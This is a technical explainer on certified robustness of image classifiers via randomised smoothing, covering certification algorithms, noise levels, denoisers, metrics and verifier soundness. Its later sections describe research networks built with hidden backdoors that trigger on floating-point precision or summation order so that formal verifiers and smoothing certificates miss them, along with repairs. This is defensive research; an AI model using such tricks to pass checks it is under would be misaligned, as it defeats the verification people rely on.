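The result resembles the Lipschitz certificates of the previous section. Φ⁻¹ converts each class's probability to a number of standard deviations, which can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The gap between two classes therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit, and R is the gap divided by that rate.

R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, without further information about f. For any change to x longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has exactly these probabilities at x but whose vote no longer favours A after the change. They assume that p_A + p_B ≤ 1, which loses no generality because p_B can always be lowered to 1 − p_A.

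The true radius of a particular smoothed classifier can still be much larger than R. In the one-number example, p_A = 0.54 at x = 0, so R is only about 0.1. But B's share of the vote is largest when the noise is centred on the midpoint of B's interval, which is x = 0, so it never exceeds 46%. The smoothed classifier therefore predicts A for every x, and its true radius is infinite.

### From differential privacy to the exact radius

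The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide the effect of any single record in a database. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treated an image as a database and its pixels as records. Its system, PixelDP, adds noise to a classifier that scores each class between 0 and 1, then predicts the class with the highest average score.

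Let β and γ be the two privacy parameters, usually written ε and δ. If the noisy classifier satisfies the privacy definition for all changes up to a given size, no such change can reduce an average score s below (s − γ)/e^β or raise it above e^β·s + γ. The top class therefore stays ahead if

top average > e^(2β) × highest rival average + (1 + e^β)γ.

PixelDP produced the first certificates for a large ImageNet classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues reported about 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, with a loss of 8.5 percentage points in clean accuracy.

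The privacy bound was sound but loose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) obtained larger radii using the Rényi divergence, a different measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a vote with p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the privacy bound certifies a radius of about 0.28, the Rényi bound about 0.95 and the formula of Cohen and colleagues 1.16. The gain comes entirely from better proofs, since the classifier and the noise are the same in all three cases.

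### The certification algorithm

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the algorithm estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure, with α as the failure probability:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns the guessed class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that exceeds the true value with probability at most α = 0.001.
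4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. If all n samples agree, that probability is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n).

With σ = 0.5, if the classifier assigns all 100,000 samples to the guessed class, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations, so R is about 1.91. If it assigns 99,000 samples to that class, the bound is 0.98899, which corresponds to 2.29 standard deviations, and R is about 1.15. The guessed class needs about 50,500 of the 100,000 samples to receive any certificate.

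The fresh samples in the second step keep the error rate at α. Suppose that f returns two classes equally often, so that any certificate would be false. If the algorithm used the same samples to choose its guess and compute the bound, an unusually high count for either class would produce a false certificate, with probability up to 2α. When the guess is fixed beforehand, only a high count for that class can do so. A wrong guess doesn't raise the error rate above α either. A class that is not the most likely one has a true probability of at most 1/2, so the bound can exceed 1/2 only if it exceeds the true value, which happens with probability at most α. Otherwise the algorithm abstains.

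The procedure uses 1 − p_A in place of p_B, which avoids estimating the other classes' probabilities separately. Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining votes tend to go to a single class, so this usually reduces the certified radius only slightly. However, some certificates are lost. If f returns A 45% of the time and no other class more than 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5, but the algorithm abstains because A has less than half the vote.

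### Why more samples barely raise the ceiling

The table gives the certified radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The last column shows the radius if p_A were known exactly and equal to the share in the first column.

| Samples that agree | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 | p_A known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
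| 100% | 1.23 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 2.17 | Unlimited |

At 90% or 99% agreement, 100,000 samples give almost the full radius. When all n samples agree, the algorithm returns the largest radius it can for that n, and this maximum grows slowly with n. Even then, f might return another class with a probability of up to about 6.9/n. Ten times as many samples make this bound ten times smaller, but the tail of a Gaussian falls so steeply that the radius grows by only about half a standard deviation of the noise.

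Doubling the ceiling from 1.91 to 3.81 would take more than 500 trillion samples. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet, that is about 19,000 years for one image. The steep tail also means that a stricter failure probability lowers the ceiling only slightly. At n = 100,000, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the ceiling from 1.91 to 1.82.

The ceiling is visible in the ImageNet results. For σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 57%. Its certified accuracy was 46% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. (A summary table in the paper lists 19% at radius 2 for this noise level, which the ceiling makes impossible. The detailed results show that the 19% is for σ = 1.) The ceiling is proportional to σ, so certifying larger radii requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy.

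### Predicting takes far fewer runs than certifying

A user who needs only the label can stop sampling much earlier. The prediction algorithm runs f on n noisy copies and compares the counts of the two most common classes. It returns the more common one if a statistical test at significance level α shows that the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and otherwise abstains. The probability of returning a class other than g(x) is at most α. With 100 samples and α = 0.001, a split of 67 to 33 is just enough to return a class.

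On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to predict with 100 runs of the network and 110 seconds to certify with 100,100 runs. The next table shows how the number of runs affected prediction at σ = 0.25.

| Runs per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 runs, the algorithm abstained mostly on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway, so the smaller sample lowers accuracy by only four points.

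An attacker can make abstentions much more common, even within the certified radius. Suppose p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, so the radius is 1.16. In the worst case, a change of length 1.1 reduces the share of A votes to 55%. The smoothed classifier still predicts A, but with 100 samples the prediction procedure needs at least 67 votes for A and would abstain about 99% of the time. With 10,000 samples it would almost always return A. The certificate therefore rules out a change of label but not an abstention. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius instead, within which the top class keeps at least a set lead.

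Certifying at a small radius also takes fewer samples. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input as typical. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000, of which 50 determine the label and 1,950 the certificate. To certify a radius of only 0.14 at σ = 0.5 with a failure probability of 0.05, about 63% of those 1,950 samples have to agree on the label. The method certifies 56% of ImageNet images with the correct label at these settings.

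Lecuyer and colleagues describe two ways to use certificates in practice. An operator can certify each input as it arrives, act only on certified predictions and send the rest to a person. Or the operator can certify a test set once to estimate certified accuracy, then use the shorter prediction algorithm in service. Certifying an arriving input is useful even if an attacker has already changed it, because if the certificate has radius r and the original input lies within r of the altered one, g gives both the same label.

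### Which classifier the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g and gives no guarantee about the base classifier f. In the one-number example, the certificate at x = 0 guarantees that g predicts A within a distance of about 0.1, yet f predicts B at every point in that range. Anyone who certifies g but deploys f to avoid repeated runs has no certificate for the deployed system. Changing σ or updating f also leaves the deployed system without a certificate, because either change produces a new smoothed classifier.

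In return, the method needs only f's answers to queries. The proof holds for every f, even one that gives random answers, so the user doesn't need the weights, the architecture or any record of the training. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the method works even for models that users can reach only through an online interface. If the service rounds or clips the noisy image before classifying it, that step counts as part of f, so the proof still holds. However, most ordinary classifiers get few certificates unless their training included noisy images or another model removes the noise first.

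The user must control the noise. The attacker may know f, σ and the original input, but must choose the altered input without knowing what noise the user will draw. Zargarbashi and colleagues meet this condition by drawing fresh noise for every query. If the user kept the same 100 noise patterns and the attacker learned them, the attacker could search for an alteration that changes the result of the vote on those 100 copies. The theorem would not rule this out, because it concerns the vote over all possible noise.

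## Choosing the noise and the model beneath it

The theorem behind randomised smoothing holds for every base classifier and every noise level σ, but many combinations yield very few certificates. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) ran the standard algorithm on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. With a network trained only on clean images, it certified the correct label, however small the radius, for 8.4% of test images. With training on noisy images, the figure was 63.4%.

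### What a larger σ gains and loses

With 100,000 samples, the algorithm never certifies a radius above 3.81σ, so a small σ limits the radius. Too much noise, however, moves the copies out of the region where the base classifier is correct. Suppose x is a single number and f predicts class A between −1 and 1 and class B elsewhere. The table shows typical results at x = 0 with 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001.

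| σ | Share of votes for A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | None |

Images behave similarly. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports certified accuracy for three ImageNet networks, each trained and certified with the same noise level σ. At radius 0, an image counts towards certified accuracy if the algorithm confirms a majority for the correct class.

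| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 26.0% | 19.4% | 12.2% |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers certified accuracy at radius 0 by 23 percentage points, but the network with σ = 0.25 has no certificates beyond radius 0.95. The best σ depends on the radius the user needs.

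Heavy noise also tends to spread the votes over more classes, so the standard algorithm's shortcut of replacing p_B with 1 − p_A underestimates the radius by more. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the formula with both probabilities then gives more accurate radii. For example, with σ = 1, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the shortcut gives a radius of 0.25 and the full formula gives 0.77.

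### A separate σ for each input

The σ that gives the largest radius also varies from image to image, but choosing it separately for each input would invalidate the certificate. Suppose a rule picks σ = 0.25 at x and the algorithm certifies a radius of 0.8. At an altered input 0.5 away, the rule might pick σ = 1, which produces a different smoothed classifier that the certificate at x doesn't cover. Some earlier methods avoided this by storing a region and its σ for each input as it arrived, but their answers then depended on earlier inputs.

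*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certifies the choice of σ as well as the label. It uses two smoothed classifiers. The first, the variance estimator, chooses a σ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Its own noise level is fixed, so the usual theorem gives a radius within which its choice stays the same. The second labels the image using the chosen σ and has its own radius. The certified radius is the smaller of the two. For example, if the estimator's radius is 0.6 and the labelling radius is 0.8, no change shorter than 0.6 can alter σ, and with σ unchanged, no such change can alter the label.

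Either certificate could be false through bad luck in sampling, so the two failure probabilities add. The system allows each one 0.0005 to keep the total at 0.001. With 10,000 samples and σ = 1, this lowers the ceiling only from 3.20 to 3.17. Sun, Mao and Vechev also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The estimator was trained on target probabilities proportional to exp(radius), with each training image's radius measured at every candidate σ using only 100 noisy copies. An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 gets a target of 71% for the middle value. For radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the target is only 36%, because a wrong choice there reduces the radius by just 0.1. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

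### Making the base classifier withstand noise

The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, as Cohen and colleagues did, so that the network learns from the same kind of input it receives during certification.

SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. For each training image, it searches for a small change that makes the class probabilities, averaged over several noisy copies, as wrong as possible. It averages probabilities rather than counting votes because the search needs a gradient, which a vote count does not have. It then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered image. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 28.6% to 36.8%, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 57.2% to 53.6%.

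Both methods require training a classifier for the purpose. In 2020 Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an existing classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. Training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's prediction worked better than training it to reproduce the clean image.

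Carlini and colleagues removed the need to train anything in 2022 by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they learn to do so by estimating the noise in images that mix signal and noise in known proportions. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, set out the calculation. If a is the fraction of the variance that comes from the signal at a given step, the right step is the one where

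√((1 − a)/a) = σ.

For σ = 0.5 this gives a = 0.8. The method multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, about 0.89, to match what the model saw in training, and asks for an estimate ε̂ of the noise in units of σ. Subtracting σε̂ from the original noisy image gives the denoised one. With ε for the true noise in the same units, the result is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Carlini and colleagues used a single step because repeated steps take longer and their errors accumulate. The method also has a weakness, because its formula multiplies any error in the noise estimate by σ. In tests on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that denoised images lay further from the originals as σ grew, so the classifier received inputs unlike its training data. They retrained the classifier on denoised images, choosing the noise to maximise the classifier's loss, and report higher certified accuracy on MNIST,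 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Heavy noise can destroy information that no denoiser can restore. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) added heavy noise to clean photographs, denoised them and passed them to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. With the smallest version of the model, classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to 80.6%, and a measure of how well it outlined objects fell from 79.3% to 61.3%. In one picture the denoiser removed a boat. Light noise did almost no harm, but at that level the strongest of three attacks still reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%. The experiments included no vote over noisy copies and no certificates.

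### ImageNet results from 2019 to 2025

The first three rows below give the best certified accuracy among the noise levels tested, at each radius. The last two rows each describe a single system that chooses σ for each image. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, picks the largest σ that yields a certificate.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | 66.7% | 49.4% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
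| SmoothAdv (2019) | 65.3% | 55.5% | 43.3% | 36.8% | 26.9% |
| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing (2025) | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The later training methods that Sun, Mao and colleagues tested gained at most one point over SmoothAdv at these radii. Diffusion denoising gained about nine points at radii 0.5 and 1, but nothing at 1.5 or 2. It used much larger models, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. Part of the shortfall at 1.5 may come from sampling, since the last three rows use 10,000 noisy copies and the first two use 100,000. At σ = 0.5, an image can get a radius of 1.5 only if at most three of 10,000 copies disagree, or about 100 of 100,000.

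Dual Randomized Smoothing improves on Multiscale by 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 points at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. (The paper's headline gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% are relative.) But diffusion denoising with one well-chosen σ does better at every radius in the table, even though its classifier had no extra training. A perfect choice of σ for each image could never do worse than a fixed σ with the same classifier, so the loss must come from the estimator, which sometimes picks the wrong σ or has too small a radius of its own. A fixed σ is therefore the better choice when the required radius is known in advance. The dual system suits users who want useful certificates at several radii from one model.

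At higher noise levels, more denoising steps may help. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used the original image to guide the denoising over many steps. The steps can draw on the original image only until they use up a budget fixed in advance, so the usual radius formula still holds. At σ = 2, with five votes per noisy copy, the method raised accuracy at radius 0 from 26.8% to 32.0%. At σ = 1, one-step denoising was slightly better. The tests used only 250 images, so each figure has a standard error of about three points.

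Comparisons between papers are less reliable than the reported decimal places imply. Zargarbashi and colleagues used the same kinds of diffusion model and classifier as Sun, Mao and Vechev at σ = 0.5, also with 10,000 samples, but measured 59.4% at radius 0 rather than 74.4%. Sampling error cannot explain a 15-point gap, so the set-ups must differ in some other way.

### Why the average radius misleads

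Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as 0. But the radius rises steeply as the vote approaches unanimity. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds over 0.7 to its radius, slightly more than raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on another. Training can therefore improve the average by raising p_A slightly on easy images while neglecting hard ones.

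Even a useless classifier that always predicts the same class can have a high average certified radius. On a test set with two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples per image, it gets the maximum radius of 3.81 on half the images and zero on the rest, so it averages 1.91. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image averages only about 1.3. With 100 samples per image, the first classifier averages 0.750 and the second 0.756, so the ranking depends on the number of samples.

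Sun and colleagues then showed that real training can exploit this. They discarded hard CIFAR-10 images during training, gave easy ones more weight and chose noise that was difficult for the network.

| Training method, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
| CAT-RS (2023) | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% |
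| Hard images discarded | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% |

The method that ignores hard images has the highest average radius and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. The progress at large radii is real, but the average radius doesn't show the accuracy lost to achieve it. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted the base model and claimed the best results to date, seven based the claim on average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ, together with the distribution of p_A across the test set. Readers can also use the distribution to calculate the radii for a different number of samples.

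### Cheaper certification and what it guarantees

Certifying an ImageNet image with 100,000 samples takes about two minutes. Stopping early saves time, but ordinary confidence bounds are valid only if the number of samples is fixed in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the count looks favourable will stop too often on lucky runs. Voráček (2024) used confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample count simultaneously, so the chance of a false certificate for each input is still at most α. When Lin and colleagues timed the method on ImageNet, it took 24.9 seconds per image, compared with 123.5 for the standard algorithm, and its certified accuracy was within half a point of the standard algorithm's.

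Other methods give up part or all of that guarantee. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta trained a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. Depending on the model and σ, its predictions overestimated the radius for 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. The method doesn't bound the error on a new image, so these radii are estimates rather than certificates.

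Lin and colleagues propose Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which replaces the noisy runs with a calculation. The method runs the network once and computes how the features in its last hidden layer respond to small changes in the input. It treats that response as linear and approximates the noise's effect on the logits with a Gaussian distribution. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The method draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and uses a lower confidence bound on that frequency as p_A. On CIFAR-10 this takes 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8.

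Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the error from treating the network as linear or from the conversion. Their theorem bounds the conversion error for small logit variance, up to an unspecified constant, but the radius formula does not account for this error.

Their results also suggest that the total error is large. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, without noise training, they report 75.2% certified accuracy at radius 1. That radius requires the model to assign at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies to the correct class. Yet the standard algorithm, which counts the model's actual predictions on those copies, could confirm even a bare majority for only 8.4% of images. Both figures cannot be correct for the same smoothed classifier, so there is no basis for treating the 75.2%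 as certified accuracy.

Proxy certificates, from Zargarbashi and colleagues, keep a genuine but weaker guarantee. The proxy runs the classifier on one noisy copy and approves the input if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the user runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and counts those that the proxy approves but the full certificate does not. For a permitted error rate α and radius r, the threshold must satisfy

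(1 + count)/(1 + number of images) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

The right-hand side is smaller than α because an attacker can shift the input to make approval more likely. With α = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and 500 images, the right-hand side is 2.7% at r = 0.14, which allows a count of up to 12. At r = 0.5, the count can be at most 1. At r = 0.75, even a count of 0 doesn't pass with 500 images, and the user would need more than 1,200.

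The resulting guarantee is an average over future inputs. The probability that the proxy approves an input whose label an attacker has changed is at most 5%, provided the clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The error rate can be higher for a particular image or class. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. On ImageNet at r = 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, so up to 9% of the approvals could be false without violating the guarantee. The guarantee no longer applies if an attacker can choose which images to submit, because that changes the distribution.

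In return, the number of network runs at that radius falls from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 determine the label. Certified accuracy falls from 56.1% to 48.5%, and at r = 0.5 it falls from 47.6% to 28.0%. Running the full certificate on every input that the proxy rejects recovers the lost approvals but raises the average number of runs to 829, and the guarantee still holds only on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using proxies where a bounded error rate is tolerable, such as when auditing large data sets.

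### Noise for other distances

Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 distance. For ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all input values, uniform noise works well and has a short proof. Let the noise in each input value be uniform between −λ and λ. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the old and new noise regions are two overlapping cubes. The part of the old cube outside the new one has a probability of at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so class A can lose at most that share of the vote. It therefore keeps its majority as long as

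‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

With λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.8 for any number of input values. In Lin and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, uniform noise, following Yang and colleagues (2020), certified 30.8% of images at ℓ1 radius 3. The better of two methods with Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak at zero, certified 18.2%.

No comparable noise exists for ℓ∞ distance. An ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d for an input with d values, and √d is about 388 for a standard ImageNet input. Certifying an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 this way requires an R of 12.2. Even with a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, over three times the full range of a pixel.

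Changing the shape of the noise does not help much, as a classifier that depends only on average brightness shows. Suppose each pixel gets independent noise with standard deviation 0.5. The noise in the image's average brightness then has a standard deviation of only 0.5/388, or 0.0013. If the classifier assigns 99% of noisy copies to class A, the average brightness is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. An attacker can cover that distance by adding 0.003 to every pixel, which is less than 1/255. The average of so many independent values is nearly Gaussian whatever the shape of the noise, so the calculation hardly changes for other distributions. A smoothing certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the same p_A, including this one, so its radius cannot exceed 0.003 per pixel, which Gaussian noise already achieves.

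Three groups proved general versions of this limit in 2020. Kumar and colleagues showed that for a broad class of independent noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence and proved that any noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier must have a typical size proportional to ε√d in at least 99% of the pixels. As d grows, this noise eventually obscures the image. Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit for any certificate that uses only the class frequencies under noise. Larger ℓ∞ radii for high-dimensional images therefore require more information about the base classifier than these frequencies provide.

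## Checking that a certificate is sound

A certificate can be false even when the theorems behind the method are correct, because computers round numbers, verification programs have bugs, and a smoothing run can draw an unlucky sample. A dishonest developer can exploit all three. A false certificate looks just like a true one, so someone has to check for errors.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

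Most verifiers prove statements about the network as a function of real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in 32-bit precision, 53 in 64-bit) and rounds the rest away. As a result, the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits and is rounded to 2²⁴. Reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, it gives 1.

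In an ordinary network these rounding errors are tiny and matter only when the margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such cases in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They took 32 test images and moved each one close to the edge of what the complete verifier MIPVerify would certify. MIPVerify declared the network robust on all the originals and all the near-boundary versions. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the originals and none of the near-boundary versions. Its loose bounds happened to leave room for rounding error.

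That protection disappears if an attacker can choose the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that compares a computed value with a constant of 10⁻⁷, so rounding alone can decide the class. Multiplying the outputs by ten million and clipping them to between −2 and 2 makes the scores look natural.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues attacked the verifier's arithmetic in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They designed a few neurons in which very large weights cancel, leaving a small term that decides the class. The solver inside MIPVerify lost that term to rounding and reported robustness that the network did not have. The same neurons formed a backdoor when inserted into an ordinary network, and MIPVerify missed it completely. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected other attacks to follow.

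In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), from the same research group, built networks that detect the environment they are running in. The detector is a single neuron that computes a sum such as ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2²⁴ or 2⁵³. Its output depends on the precision or the order of addition, and one of the possible values switches on a backdoor that changes the predicted class. One version of an MNIST network with such detectors added classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit precision and 0.11% in 32-bit.

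Another version depended on the order in which numbers were added. In PyTorch on a GPU, it scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once. In a different library on a CPU, the pattern was reversed.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images and counted a set-up as sound only if it certified none of those images.

| Backdoor | Set-ups that missed it | Did it activate in the tested environments? |
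|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, easy to cover | 0 of 10 | Yes, in several |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 | Yes, in one |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 | No |
| Zombori and colleagues' network | 3 of the 8 with a result | Not part of this test |

The precision row is the most worrying because it is easy to make the mistake of verifying in 64-bit and deploying in 32-bit. Nobody has seen the hardest order-based backdoor activate, but it could on other hardware.

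These verifiers already bound the real-number network correctly, but the deployed network is a different function, so better arithmetic inside the verifier would not help. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the order of addition is fixed and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, as it often does on parallel hardware, bounds computed in one order can exclude a value that another order produces. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

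A cruder safeguard avoids that search by widening the bounds at every layer to allow for rounding error. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error of a sum of n terms, added in any order, to about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 terms with absolute values adding up to 100, this is about 0.006. Widening the bounds by this amount would cover every order of addition, but some certificates would be lost. For the detector neuron the amount is about 6, so the widened bounds would include both 0 and 1, and the verifier could not miss the backdoor. Fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as an alternative, also has a bounded rounding error.

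### Rounding in randomised smoothing

The smoothing theorem holds for every base classifier, but it assumes exact Gaussian noise and exact addition. Suppose x is a single 32-bit floating-point number, and f predicts A if its input is a whole multiple of 2⁻²⁴ and B otherwise. At x = 1, rounding makes every noisy copy a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, so f labels them all A. With σ = 0.3 and 100,000 samples, the certified radius is 1.14. At x = 0, small noise values keep their finer digits, and f labels about 65% of the copies B. The smoothed classifier's label therefore changes at distance 1, which is inside the certified radius.

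Voráček and Hein, in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2023), showed that floating-point rounding can make a certificate false. They built a classifier that gets a certified radius of 1.26 at a point with an adversarial example at distance 0.8, then extended the method to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. These classifiers were built to exploit rounding, and there is no sign that ordinary ones do so by accident.

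The repair is to round the noise to a fixed grid that also contains the pixel values, then add the two exactly. Because the pixel values already lie on the grid, this gives the same result as adding the unrounded noise exactly and then rounding the sum. The rounding therefore counts as part of the base classifier, so the original theorem applies again. The certificate covers altered images whose values lie on the grid, including every image stored in the usual 256 levels. Voráček and Hein report essentially the same speed and the same certificates as ordinary smoothing on the standard classifiers they tested.

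### Wrong answers from verification software

Arithmetic is only one source of error in a verifier. In the main track of the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Agate, an early prototype, had 955. Five of the 13 tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

These errors are not all false proofs, because the count includes claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors on a benchmark of 1,080 properties of text classifiers, of which 418 are true and 662 false. It correctly proved 390 of the true ones, so at most 28 of the errors concern true properties and at least 58 concern false ones. On the false ones, NeuralSAT either issued a false proof or correctly reported a violation without a valid counterexample, and the published totals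 do not separate the two. Its other eight errors were on SoundnessBench, which tests verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples, and another tool found a valid counterexample in each case.

α,β-CROWN's single error was on a SoundnessBench instance that the results list as unsettled. A counterexample that exposed a false proof would have settled the instance, so this was probably a rejected counterexample. False proofs that nobody refutes do not appear in the count at all.

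Rounding also complicates checking a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted an input as a counterexample even if it met the conditions only within a small tolerance. Suppose the smallest margin in a region is 0.00005. The network is robust there, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 an input with that margin passes as a counterexample, so a proof and a refutation could both count as correct.

In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly and recomputed the output with a fixed version of one reference program. If the output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program also rounds.

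### Tests with known answers

Tools can agree and all be wrong, so it helps to test them on problems whose answers are known in advance. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, generate such problems with a framework called VeriStress-GT. One of their constructions starts with a layer that computes

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

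which equals t for every x between a and b. Any network attached to this layer, however complicated, gives a constant output over that range and is therefore robust.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 robust instances. Marabou wrongly reported five as non-robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors. They attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances, for example on instances whose radius was 99.9% of the largest robust radius.

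Some of the labels are uncertain, although the "GT" in the framework's name stands for ground truth. For 22 instances with polynomial networks, a numerical search from 50 starting points found no counterexample, which is not a proof. Another 31 rely on a radius computed by a MILP solver, the kind of program that Zombori and colleagues fooled. The remaining 172 have a proof on paper.

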